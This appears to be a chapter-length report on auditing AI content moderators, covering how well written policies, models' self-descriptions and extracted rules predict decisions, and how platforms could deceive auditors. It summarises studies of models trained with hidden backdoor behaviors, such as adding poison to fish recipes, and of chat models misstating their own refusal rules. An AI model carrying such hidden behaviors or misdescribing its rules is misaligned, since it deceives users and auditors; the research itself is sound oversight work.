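Researchers have tested all three kinds of summary, mostly in the laboratory. Extracted rules reproduced roughly nine in ten decisions of small text classifiers, while chat models' descriptions of their own rules predicted between a quarter and four fifths of their behavior. Results for written policies varied most, with a policy predicting a model's decisions well when its wording was precise or violations were common, and poorly on ordinary traffic.

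### How far a policy predicts a model told to follow it

If a language model receives the policy with every post, the policy should be a good summary of what the model does. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. Two of the researchers judged each post against Bluesky's definitions of labels such as "threat", "porn" and "rude", and a third settled disagreements. Their judgments show which posts a careful reader would expect to be labeled under the policy.

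The team then gave several language models Bluesky's policy and had them label the same posts. The table covers 1,000 posts sampled at random from the whole network and 1,000 that Bluesky had already labeled. The team measured precision (the share of flags that were right) and recall (the share of violations caught) against the readers' judgments.

| System | Random posts: precision | Random posts: recall | Labeled posts: precision | Labeled posts: recall |
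|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Bluesky's live moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The readers' judgments stand for the policy, so a model's precision also measures the policy's fidelity on the posts that the model flagged. The policy predicted 87% or 88% of each model's flags on posts that Bluesky had labeled, but only 31% to 55% on random posts, although neither the policy nor the models had changed. The readers found violations in about five in six of the labeled posts but in only 2.7% of the random ones, and when violations are that rare, a few mistaken flags can outnumber the correct ones. The random sample better represents live traffic, but it contained fewer than thirty violations, so its percentages are rough.

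Models given only the 242-word label definitions flagged far more random posts than the readers did. Adding the enforcement rules, which set out each label's scope and exceptions, roughly halved the number of flags. A summary that gives the general rule but omits the exceptions will therefore probably predict too many removals. Bluesky's rules for its human moderators are not public, so the team used those of Hive, the company whose software applies six of the nine main labels.

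Two models can also interpret the same policy differently. Gemma 4 often chose "sexual" where Qwen 3.5 chose "porn", and "rude" where Qwen found no violation. Gemma labeled one crude post about Christ "intolerance", focusing on the religious target, while Qwen focused on the language and labeled it "rude". When two of the researchers reviewed the disputes between "rude" and "no violation", they agreed on which model had decided better in only 40% of cases. The policy doesn't predict a definite label for posts like these, so an auditor would struggle to show that either model had departed from it.

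A model's earlier training can outweigh the written policy it is given. Llama Guard 4 is a version of Llama 4 that its developer trained to detect a fixed list of harms. When the team gave it Bluesky's policy, 16% of its flags on random posts matched the readers' judgments, compared with 30% for the ordinary Llama 4 with the same policy.

The researchers also tried replacing the detailed policy with past decisions, using ten typical examples of each label and ten harmless posts. Gemini did about as well as before. Gemma's recall on random posts rose from 0.67 to 0.92 and its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31, so it caught more violations but also wrongly flagged more posts. A moderator that works from precedents needs a different kind of summary, because the examples in its instructions are part of the rule.

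### What Bluesky's live moderation did

In the same data, Bluesky had labeled only 12% of the random posts that the readers considered violations of the written policy. If someone had used the policy to predict Bluesky's labels, about seven in eight of the predicted labels would have been wrong. These predictions would still have matched about 98% of all decisions, but predicting that Bluesky labels nothing would have matched more than 99%.

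The labels that Bluesky did apply match the policy more closely. The readers found violations in about five in six of the labeled posts, although the sample drew equally from nine categories, so it doesn't represent a typical day. They also found violations in 35% of another 1,000 posts that closely resembled labeled ones but had no label.

These gaps may exist because Hive's software missed the posts, Bluesky set its thresholds high, or human moderators never saw them. The readers may also have misjudged some posts, since they were researchers without professional moderation experience and saw each post without the conversation around it. People also assign three of the nine labels, so the comparison can't isolate the AI moderator. Still, it illustrates that written policies list what is forbidden but not how much of it the platform finds.

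### A model built to follow the text

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to make decisions match written policy by training a model to apply whatever policy it receives. The model has 9 billion parameters and can run on a single consumer graphics card. Its two lead developers work for Zentropi, the company that released it.

The training data includes the same post several times, with different policies and different correct answers. A post containing a subtle insult, for example, breaks a strict hate-speech policy but not one that forbids only violent threats. The model can't succeed by learning what hateful posts usually look like, so it has to use the policy.

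This works only if each policy has a clear answer for each post. To find unclear wording, the team drafted a policy, had a language model rephrase it without changing its meaning, and used an automated tool to label the same posts under both versions. Where the labels differed, a person checked which was more faithful to the policy's text, and the team revised the wording. They repeated this until the labels almost always matched. An auditor could test a behavioral summary the same way, since a summary is too vague if a harmless rephrasing changes its predictions.

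The developers tested CoPE on posts and policy versions that it had not seen in training. They report F1, a score that combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*) and is low if either is low.

| Type of content | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 90% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% |
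| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% |

The policy predicted 89% of CoPE's flags for hate speech but only 69% for harassment. Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether the data or the difficulty of the category caused the lower figure. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset from other researchers, the F1 was 84%.

These are good results for a small model, but the conditions were favorable. All five sets in the table are the developers' own, every test was in English, and an AI tool produced most of the labels. On live traffic, where violations are rare, precision would probably be lower, as it was for the models on Bluesky.

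The developers also avoided policies that require judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended. The imaginary platform's exception for people who quote a slur "to condemn it" is a rule about intention. To make it testable in this way, the platform would have to describe visible features of the post, such as quotation marks around the slur and a statement that it is wrong. The policy would then predict the model's decisions better, but it would not protect people who condemn a slur less explicitly.

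### What chat models say about their own rules

Developers rarely write down a complete set of rules for which requests a chat model should refuse. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their rules and checked whether their decisions followed those rules. All four models are well behind today's best.

For each of 45 categories of harmful request, Mittal asked each model what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, and whether the framing of the request matters, and had it sum up its policy in one sentence. A judge model then classified the stated rules as absolute (no exceptions), conditional (named exceptions) or adaptive (also dependent on how the user frames the request). Mittal also sent the models harmful requests from the same categories in new conversations, without reminding them of what they had said. These included versions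 in dialect, in text-message spelling and in other languages.

The consistency score is the share of requests on which a model's behavior matched its stated rule, averaged over the categories.

| Model | Consistency | Categories with an absolute rule | Refusals, original requests | Refusals, reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 44% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 20% | 67% | 23% |
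| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 76% | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.25 | 80% | 56% | 19% |

The two models that claimed the most absolute rules were the least consistent. DeepSeek stated that it always refused requests for religious proselytizing, but it broke this rule on all ten test items in that category. For example, it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when a user asked for one. o4-mini was the most consistent, but it gave no testable rule for 13 of the 45 categories, in some cases replying only that it couldn't share that information. All four models stated the same type of rule in only five categories, so an auditor can't use one model's self-description as a guide to another's.

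The scores warrant some caution. On harmful requests, a refusal counted as correct whichever type of rule the model had stated, so a model that refused nearly everything would score well even if it described its exceptions wrongly. DeepSeek, one of the four models tested, also sorted the rules, though a second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with it on 87% of them. When the cloud provider's filter blocked a request before the model could answer, Mittal counted that as a refusal by the model.

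A moderator's task is also different because the moderator judges someone else's post, often with the policy in its instructions. This could make its self-description more accurate or merely more likely to repeat the policy. In the Bluesky study, which comes closer to this situation, Majumdar and colleagues divided the policy into 177 rules and asked models to justify their labels by citing passages from it. Gemma 4 never cited half of the rules, and 40% were cited by neither Gemma nor Qwen 3.5. The two models tended to cite similar rules when they chose the same label, but their citations diverged when they disagreed.

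The citations therefore give some information about how each model interprets the policy. They don't show that the cited rule led to the decision, because a model can produce a label first and then cite a passage that fits it. A researcher could test this by deleting the cited rule from the instructions and checking whether the label changes.

### Training models to describe themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a deletion test of this kind to produce training data. They gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and then removed the hint. This changed the answer in about half the cases. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

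Before this training, the model predicted the outcome exactly in 8.9% of cases, and its usual answer was that the hint made no difference. After training, it was exactly right in 83.4%. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.1% after training to predict the same outcomes, which suggests that a model has some advantage in describing itself.

An auditor could ask a moderator whether it would still remove a post if a slur were deleted. An auditor with access to the moderator could instead delete the slur and resubmit the post, which would be more reliable than any prediction. Training a moderator to describe its own decisions would therefore mainly help the auditor choose which of many possible changes to test. Li and colleagues used tens of thousands of example explanations for training, and they warn that when the stakes are high, people must always check such accounts by more rigorous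 methods.

A moderator may also learn a rule that nobody intended, like the imaginary classifier's rule about slurs in short posts. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied models that had acquired hidden behaviors in training. One switched to French whenever a prompt contained a certain code, and another added poisonous ingredients to fish recipes. The researchers used each model's weights and training data to train a small add-on, which was meant to make the model describe what it had learned.

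They tested seven such models and one control without a hidden behavior. Each answered 100 general questions about itself five times, and a question counted as a success if at least one of the five answers described the right behavior. The average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier method. However, 29% of all answers confidently described some other unusual behavior, compared with 59% for the earlier one.

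An auditor who doesn't already know the hidden behavior can't tell which of the five answers to believe, so they should treat the answers as leads to test. The answers seem to reflect the model as well as its training data. In the French example, the success rate was at most 8% while the model was still learning the behavior, and rose above 50% after the model had learned it.

Only one of these studies checked the self-description of a system in everyday use. For *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) built a companion chatbot, Lita, which nine colleagues used for about a month. They compared the chatbot's claims about itself with its users' impressions, its logs and its source code, and classified each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

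According to Lita's self-description, talking with people had changed it, but the logs showed that the mechanism for accumulating those changes had never worked. The software split sentences at spaces to recognize repeated observations, but Lita's entries were in Japanese and contained no spaces. The same fault disabled a second layer of its memory. Users still rated Lita's recall of earlier conversations above the midpoint of the scale, because the layer that stored facts about them worked.

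Lita isn't a moderator, and nine users are very few, but a platform could easily make the same kind of mistake. A language model's self-description might mistakenly include a check for quoted slurs that has never run on Japanese posts. Questioning the model would not reveal the fault, but checking its logs might.

How well an explanation is written doesn't show whether it is accurate, either. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of their model's written explanations did not depend on the quality of the estimates behind them. In their study of mathematics students, 98.8% of the explanations passed a check against the calculations they were supposed to describe, but such a check can't detect errors in the calculations themselves.

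### How J-Miner extracts rules

J-Miner, the method of Gao and colleagues, doesn't ask the model anything. It looks for words that the model's internal states resemble and builds a rule from them. The procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers train a small language model to sort texts into two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic, and then freeze it.
2. As this classifier processes a text, they convert its internal state at each position into words from its own vocabulary, and keep the three strongest words from each layer they inspect.
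3. For each text, they record which of these words appeared anywhere. They leave out giveaways such as "toxic".
4. They compare the texts that the classifier put in each class, and keep the 16 words whose frequency differs most.
5. They fit a rule that predicts the classifier's decision from the presence or absence of these 16 words.
6. They test the rule on new texts.

Across the six main tasks, only about 10% of the detected words appeared in the text. In one toxic comment, for example, the classifier's state at "dark" and "shameless" resembled the word "hate", which the comment did not contain.

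One version of the rule is a scorecard:

score = *b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*c*₁₆

Each *c* is 1 if the word is present in the internal states and 0 if it is absent. Each *w* is the number of points the word adds or subtracts, and *b* is a starting value. A score above zero puts the text in one class, and a score of zero or below puts it in the other. For the film comment "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the classifier's states resembled "amazing", "bad" and "worse". "Amazing" added points for a positive review, but "bad" and "worse" subtracted more. The total was −2.255, so the rule correctly predicted that the classifier would call the comment negative.

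On average, a one-word rule matched 76.7% of the classifier's decisions, and a 16-word rule matched 88.8%. Rules built from 16 words that literally appeared in the texts matched only 71.7%. The gap between the two kinds of 16-word rule was larger for toxicity, where they matched 90.5% and 61.0%. This gap is a rough measure of what access to the internal states added.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the rules identified text that mattered to the classifier. They deleted the words where the most influential signal had appeared, and compared this with deleting the same number of random words. The classifier's score moved in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often after the targeted deletions. In the toxic comment, deleting "dark" and "shameless" changed the decision to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not. This is some evidence that the rules capture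 real causes, but deleting a word can alter several signals at once, so the test can't confirm each line of the scorecard.

The readable words in the toxicity scorecard can also mislead, because each one names a pattern inside the model that may appear in posts about quite different things. A lawyer who sees "hate" in the scorecard, for example, might wrongly conclude that the classifier penalizes people for writing "hate". An auditor would need examples of posts that trigger each pattern, as well as the list of words.

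### What the 93.3% measures

The rule described so far needs the classifier's internal states. To run it on text alone, the researchers trained a second, much smaller model, called a reader, to estimate from a text which of the 16 signals the classifier would show. The scorecard stayed the same. In the best version, the reader was also trained on the classifier's decisions, and the rule matched the classifier on 93.3% of texts on average.

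| Task | What the classifier decides | Fidelity of the rules on text alone |
|---|---|---|
| SMS | Is a text message spam? | 98.7% |
| Formality | Is a sentence formal? | 95.5% |
| IMDB | Is a film review positive? | 94.2% |
| Sentiment | Is a short post positive? | 92.0% |
| Toxicity | Is an online comment toxic? | 89.8% |
| Sarcasm | Is a headline sarcastic? | 89.3% |

The rules matched more decisions with estimated signals than with the real ones (88.8%) because the reader's errors tended to push the score toward the classifier's decision. On average, the reader got 4.2 of the 16 signals wrong per text, and it got all of them right for only 17% of texts. In effect, it had learned to predict the decision, and its signal estimates reflected that prediction. The same type of reader, imitating the classifier directly without rules, matched 92.8% of decisions, which is not significantly different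 from the rules' result with estimated signals.

The 93.3% figure measures how well the reader and the scorecard together imitate the classifier, so 88.8% is the better measure of how much the readable rule explains about the classifier's own signals. A platform that quoted 93.3% for its summary would overstate how much the rules explain, because that figure includes the reader's contribution.

Most of the six tasks have little to do with moderation. Spam and toxicity are common moderation categories, but platforms don't remove posts for being informal or sarcastic. The main classifiers were also small, with 0.8 billion parameters, and each did one job without a policy, thresholds for human review or a second model. But the method carried over to other models. On four of the tasks, rules for six classifiers from four model families matched 77% to 95% of decisions. The largest of these classifiers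 had about 4 billion parameters.

The extracted rules did worst on the test that most resembles hate-speech moderation. A classifier sorted social media posts into three classes, and the rules matched its decisions on only 66% or 67% of posts, barely more than the 65% for rules based on literal words. The classifier agreed with the human labels on just 62% of posts, so it may not have had a clear rule to extract.

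The test sets for the six main tasks also contained equal numbers from each class, whereas moderators leave up nearly all posts. Suppose the toxicity rules were right about 90% of removals and 90% of the posts left up, on a platform that removes 20,000 of 1,000,000 posts. They would correctly predict 18,000 removals but also predict the removal of 98,000 posts that stayed up, so about 84% of the predicted removals would be wrong. The researchers could adjust the scorecard to predict fewer removals, but it would then miss more of the real ones.

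### The three kinds compared

| Summary | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | What the platform forbids and which exceptions it intends | Thresholds, effects of training, and violations that nobody detects | The public terms, plus any internal guidelines and instructions to the model |
| Self-description | How a model reads its instructions, and leads about unintended behavior | Parts of the system outside the model, and faults that the model has no information about | A way to question the model; training it to describe itself requires its weights as well |
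| Extracted rules | Patterns in the decisions, including unintended ones | Rare cases, and content unlike the sample | Posts with the decisions on them; J-Miner also needs the internal states |

The written policy is the easiest summary for an auditor to get, while extracted rules require much more cooperation from the platform. The summaries that are easier to get still help the auditor interpret the extracted rules. For example, an auditor who finds a rule that removes short posts containing a slur can recognize it as a fault only by knowing that the written policy protects quotations.

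None of these studies tested a self-description or a set of extracted rules on the production moderator of a social media platform. The comparison on Bluesky comes closest because it used the network's real decisions, but it was designed to evaluate language models as possible replacements. J-Miner's classifiers were trained for the experiment on public datasets, and Lita was a companion chatbot. These studies leave open how faithfully a short summary can describe a large platform's AI moderator, with several models, dozens of languages and frequent updates.

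## How could a summary mislead an auditor, and what can detect it?

The studies of written policies, self-descriptions and extracted rules tested summaries that nobody had designed to deceive. A platform under audit, however, has a reason to look good. It can choose a flattering summary of its AI moderator, or make the moderator behave better for the auditor than for users. Publishing even an accurate summary can help users exploit the moderator's rules.

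### Choosing the rules that look fairest

Fairwashing means presenting an explanation that makes a system look fairer than it is. This is possible because different rules can fit the same decisions about equally well (the Rashomon effect), and some of those rules look fairer than others.

Suppose the imaginary platform's moderator decides on 10,000 posts that contain a slur, half of them written by members of the minority the slur refers to. It removes 60% of the minority's posts and 40% of everyone else's. One set of extracted rules has a fidelity of 90% and predicts removal rates of 58% and 42%, so a reader can see the disparity. Another set has the same fidelity but predicts a removal rate of 50% for both groups. It is wrong about 1,000 posts: 500 minority posts that the moderator removed and 500 other posts that it left up. If the platform shows the auditor only the second set, it hides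 a 20-point gap even though it reports the fidelity correctly. Rules with a fidelity of 99% could still hide a 2-point gap.

*Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the term and an algorithm that searches for such rules. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) measured how well the technique works. They trained complex models on four datasets, then fitted simple models to the complex models' decisions, with a limit on how unfair the simple models could look. Even when the simple models were at most half as unfair as the originals, they matched more than 92% of decisions about income, 96% about bank marketing, 90% about credit default and 81% about reoffending.

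An auditor could not have reliably exposed these simple models by testing them on new people or waiting for the company to update its system. The simple models were about as faithful on new people as on the people used to build them. One that matched 95% of a neural network's decisions also matched 93% to 95% of the decisions of three other models trained for the same task.

Aïvodji and colleagues concluded that fidelity alone can mislead, and suggested calculating how fair and how unfair a simple model can look at a given level of fidelity. If that range is wide, a single summary is weak evidence about fairness. None of their datasets involved moderation, but the problem doesn't depend on the subject.

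An auditor who has the moderator's decisions and knows which group each author belongs to can avoid much of this problem by comparing removal rates directly. Those rates, 60% and 40% here, don't depend on which rules the platform prefers. But equal rates would not prove that the moderator applies the same standard to both groups' posts. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that explanations fitted after the fact can never certify this, because a model can produce fair outcomes through unfair reasoning.

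### Comparing fidelity across groups

If the platform provides only rules and a sample of decisions, the auditor can check whether the rules make different mistakes for different groups. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), built a detector on this idea. In the example, both sets of rules are 90% faithful, but their errors differ:

| | Honest rules | Flattering rules |
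|---|---|---|
| Minority removals reproduced | 90% | 83% |
| Other removals reproduced | 90% | 100% |
| Minority posts left up, but predicted as removed | 10% | 0% |
| Other posts left up, but predicted as removed | 10% | 17% |

The flattering rules predict too few removals for the minority and too many for everyone else. The detector combines such errors into one number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold.

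How large a gap between groups a company can hide depends on the detector's threshold. In a test on the reoffending data, the original model had a gap of 21.4 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.2, a company that knew about the detector could present a simple model with no gap and go undetected. When the threshold was 0.1, the fairest model it could present without being detected still had a gap of 10.7 points. But a very low threshold would also flag honest companies.

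Honest rules understate unfairness too. If their error rates are the same for both groups, then

gap in the rules = real gap × (share of removals reproduced − share of other posts wrongly predicted as removed)

For the honest rules in the example, this is 20 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 16 points. Shamsabadi and colleagues proved that nobody can completely eliminate this kind of distortion when a simple model imitates an unfair one, so an auditor can't treat every understated gap as a sign of deceit.

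The method also requires the auditor to know each author's group. Language is much easier to determine than ethnicity, so an auditor could more easily use the method to compare, say, English and Estonian posts.

### Cherry-picking a true explanation

A platform can also mislead by choosing which true explanation of a decision to give. A counterfactual explanation states what change would have led to a different outcome, and several may be true at once. The platform could say that the removed nine-word post would have stayed up with eleven more words. It might also be true that the post would have stayed up without the name of the ethnic group, but the platform would rather not mention that.

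Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. Suppose the platform claims to report the smallest change that would alter the moderator's decision. If either adding eleven words or deleting one would alter it, the platform's explanation about length is cherry-picked, because deleting one word is the smaller change.

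The researchers simulated a provider who claimed to report the explanation that changed the fewest facts about a person, but avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the provider's code and stated criterion found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. Among the first 100, eight explanations were worse than the best available.

Auditors with less access would find detection even harder, because the software that generates these explanations relies partly on chance. Hinns and colleagues repeated the process with different random starting values, with and without the ban on sensitive facts. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations produced under the ban changed fewer facts on average than the unrestricted ones. A high quality score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is honest, and an auditor who sees only the explanations can almost never tell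 whether they are.

A provider can also look at all the explanations before announcing a criterion that favors the one it prefers. Rerunning the code wouldn't reveal this. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the procedure in advance, including the random values, preferably through sector-wide standards. An auditor who wants extracted rules could similarly choose the sample and method before seeing any results, and extract the rules without the platform's help.

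### When the system behaves differently during an audit

Testing a summary doesn't help if the auditor tests it against a system that differs from the live one. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a platform that could switch its content moderation to a lenient model that looks unbiased during the audit, then return to a stricter and possibly biased one afterward.

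Platforms have shown outsiders something different from what users see. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public ad library, ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since updated) points to discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections.

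Such a discrepancy doesn't prove intent, since an engineer may have forgotten to update the test copy. Whether or not the error was deliberate, the faulty copy is a misstatement and can lead the auditor to the wrong conclusion.

A platform may be able to mislead an auditor by altering very few answers. Suppose an auditor submits 400 posts, 200 from each of two groups, and the platform wants to hide one percentage point of disparity. Changing one answer moves a group's removal rate by half a point, so Godinot and colleagues calculate that two changed answers would be enough. If the auditor already knew the live system's decisions on 50 of the 400 posts, chosen at random, the chance that those 50 included an altered answer would be only a little over one in five.

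### What an auditor's expectations can reveal

The 2025 study examined the case where the auditor has some idea of the right answers. On the imaginary platform, an auditor could have experts privately label 1,000 posts under the hate-speech policy. Even a good moderator would label some posts differently from the experts, so the auditor sets a tolerance, perhaps based on the error rate of the best available models. If the platform's answers differ from the experts' labels on more posts than the tolerance allows, the auditor suspects manipulation.

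The check works because a platform that alters its answers to look fair may move them further from the experts' labels. It fails if those labels show no disparity between the groups, since the alteration would then move the answers no further from them.

A check against the auditor's expectations fails if the platform knows what they are. The platform can then choose answers that look fair and stay within the auditor's tolerance. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that this is always possible if at least one set of answers meets both conditions. Public test sets are therefore a poor defense, since the platform can use them to learn what the auditor expects.

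Private labels help more on some tasks than on others. In experiments with employment data and photographs of celebrities, a manipulative company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the task was to recognize smiles, larger samples reduced the gap that a company could hide without detection almost to zero. In the other three tests, the company could still hide some unfairness even when the auditor used the maximum of 5,000 examples.

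Smiles are easy to recognize, so the auditor could set a narrow tolerance. Hate speech is much harder to recognize, so an auditor would need a wide tolerance, which would leave more room for manipulation. Private labels should work better for clear cases, such as posts that quote a slur and explicitly condemn it.

The auditor must also keep the sample secret. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that most of this research assumes the auditor is trustworthy, and considers a platform that acts through a colluding auditor. This matters under the Digital Services Act because platforms hire and pay their auditors.

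### Comparing test answers with live decisions

An auditor who relies only on the platform's test interface can't detect a manipulation good enough to pass the test. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues proved this for a platform that knows the auditor's queries and the fairness measure. They propose comparing the test answers with a second source that the platform doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see.

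In one simulation, a model gave women a positive result at only 24% of the rate for men. The test version changed about a third of women's negative results to positive ones, which was enough to pass the fairness test. The auditor had to guess people's gender from their first names, and the guesses were 94.2% accurate. With 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries, the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation. With around 340 comparisons, detection was practically certain.

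An auditor can compare the decisions of an AI moderator's test copy and the live system on exactly the same posts. Some mismatches are innocent because the platform may have updated the system, or a language model may give different verdicts on the same text. Suppose independent evidence suggests that an honest test copy would disagree with the live system on 2% of posts. In a sample of 200, the auditor would expect about four mismatches, and twenty would be very suspicious. But if the platform had persuaded the auditor that 10% was normal, twenty would look fine. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore insist that the platform must not supply the expected rate.

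Production logs are useful because the platform made the logged decisions before it knew which posts the auditor would choose. But the platform keeps the logs and could alter them. The auditor can check some entries against the notices users received or posts that are still visible.

Logs also help if the platform changes its system after the tests. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company could add without changing its answers on the audited cases. For two groups of equal size, the worst case is

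added gap = (*N* − *B*) ÷ *s*

where *N* is the number of cases in which a different decision would widen the gap, *B* is the number the auditor can check, and *s* is the size of each group. If each group has 10,000 posts and the moderator removes 200 from each, *N* is 10,000. After an auditor has checked 1,000 posts in the best possible way, the company could still create a gap of 90 percentage points.

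To do so, it would have to remove nearly all of one group's posts, and users would notice. The models in Verma and colleagues' experiments also had less room for manipulation than the formula allows. Larger samples reduced that room but did not eliminate it. Since there are no gaps between audit periods, the next auditor could find such a change in the logs.

### Hiding the auditor's questions

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed a way to test a system without revealing which answers count. Their protocol works as follows:

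1. The auditor and the platform agree on a large set of posts.
2. The platform records its system's decision on every post and commits to these answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later without detection.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers for a random sample. Encryption prevents the platform from seeing which ones.
4. The auditor measures fairness on the sample. It also includes some posts whose real decisions the auditor already knows, and any discrepancy on these reveals manipulation.

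Since the platform doesn't know the sample, it has to alter answers throughout the larger set, which makes it more likely to alter one that the auditor can check. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, so the platform reveals no more about its model. Retrieving an answer from a one-gibibyte database takes about a tenth of a second.

The researchers calculated the auditor's chance of catching a company that hides half of its unfairness. With 50 known answers, the protocol raised that chance from 68% to 90% for racial disparities in the reoffending data. On a dataset of hate speech from Twitter, it raised the chance only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

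The second result is weak partly because there was little to hide. The gap between language groups was only 0.8 percentage points, and the smallest group wrote about 8% of the posts. To hide the gap in an ordinary audit, the company would have to change only 7 of 18,225 answers. The protocol raised this to 26 of 36,450. By the same formula, the auditor would need about 5,200 known answers for a 95% chance of detection.

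Content moderation will often resemble the hate-speech case because removals are rare. When the imaginary platform removed 1.2% of a minority's posts and 0.012% of everyone else's, the rates differed a hundredfold but by only about 1.2 percentage points. An auditor could improve the chance of detecting such a disparity by sampling more posts from small groups and measuring disparities among posts that contain slurs, where removals are common.

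The protocol doesn't stop a platform from using a different model for the entire agreed set. It makes that riskier, but only if the auditor has enough known answers. If the set leaves out Estonian posts, the result also doesn't show how the model moderates them.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data or model behind it. For example, a platform could commit to one version of its classifier and then prove that this version produced a particular set of decisions. Godinot and colleagues describe earlier research that used such proofs to certify that decision trees were trained fairly and that a deployed model's decisions were fair.

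Secure hardware can run a program in an isolated part of a processor, so that the company operating the machine can't secretly change the program, and can provide evidence of which program ran. An auditor could use that evidence to check that the test system and the live system run the same classifier.

Even if both methods work perfectly, they can only give the auditor confidence that the tests reached the right system. To check that the behavioral summary is accurate, the auditor still has to compare it with the system's decisions.

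| Defense | What a good result supports | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity compared across groups | The summary doesn't make very different errors for different groups | Whether the moderator itself is fair | Knowing each author's group |
| Private test posts | The answers are close to what experts expect | Changes within the tolerance | Expert labels and strict secrecy |
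| Comparison with live decisions | The test and live systems agree on the sampled posts | Other posts, and altered logs | Stored posts, version records and an outside source |
| Hidden queries | The platform didn't tailor its answers to the sample | Changes across the whole agreed set | Many extra decisions and enough known answers |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A particular model produced the stated result | Whether the auditor measured the right thing; whether users get the same model, unless the proof covers live decisions | Heavy computation and the platform's cooperation |
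| Secure hardware | A particular program ran unaltered | Thresholds, human reviewers and other parts outside the hardware | Special equipment and trust in its manufacturer |

### Users who exploit published rules

Rules that help an auditor can also help people evade them. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites earlier research finding that moderation models are often sensitive to spelling and keyword choice. A user who knew the imaginary platform's exact thresholds, list of slurs and twenty-word limit could adapt hateful posts much faster than someone who had to guess.

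This is a good reason to withhold some details, but not the whole summary. Users need to know the rules to follow them and appeal against mistakes. Outside researchers may find errors that an auditor missed. Spammers who send thousands of messages can see which ones disappear, so secrecy probably slows them down more than it stops them.

Secrecy can also let a fault persist. If the platform hides the twenty-word limit, people who briefly condemn a slur will keep losing their posts without knowing why. The platform should fix the rule, and until then it could at least warn users that the system handles short quotations badly.

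A sensible compromise would be to publish the policy and its exceptions, the role of automation, and the measured error rates, but give exact thresholds and word lists only to auditors and regulators. The Digital Services Act requires error rates to be broken down by language, even though this can show abusers where enforcement is weak.

Test methods need similar treatment, since platforms can exploit them too. Burnat and Davidson studied scores that measure how much harmful content a recommender system shows. A detector may give different scores to versions of a hateful post that mean the same thing. If the platform shows more of the low-scoring versions, its result improves although users see just as much hate.

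Burnat and Davidson's solution is to give every version of a post the highest score that any version with the same meaning receives. In one artificial example, a platform passed if its average score was at most 0.20. With the corrected scores, at most 23.5% of a passing platform's content could be harmful, whereas the ordinary method guaranteed no limit. The correction assumes that the auditor has correctly decided which posts mean the same thing, which would take a lot of work in 24 languages. But it allows the auditor to publish the scoring method and keep only the test posts secret.

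The Digital Services Act makes a similar compromise for the audit and risk reports that very large platforms must publish. Article 42(5) lets a platform remove anything it considers likely to reveal confidential information about itself or its users, create significant security vulnerabilities, undermine public security or harm users. The platform must send the complete reports to its national regulator and the Commission, with reasons for each removal.

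Redactions under Article 42(5) limit what the public sees, but not what regulators see. But the platform makes the first decision about what to remove, and "confidential information" is a broad category. If a report gives a positive conclusion but the description of the tests is blacked out, readers can't judge the tests or the reason for hiding them. An auditor could reduce this problem by describing the type of test, the sample size and the error rate separately from the thresholds and test posts. The platform could then remove the sensitive details without hiding how good the evidence was.

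## What have audits of platforms and algorithms relied on so far?

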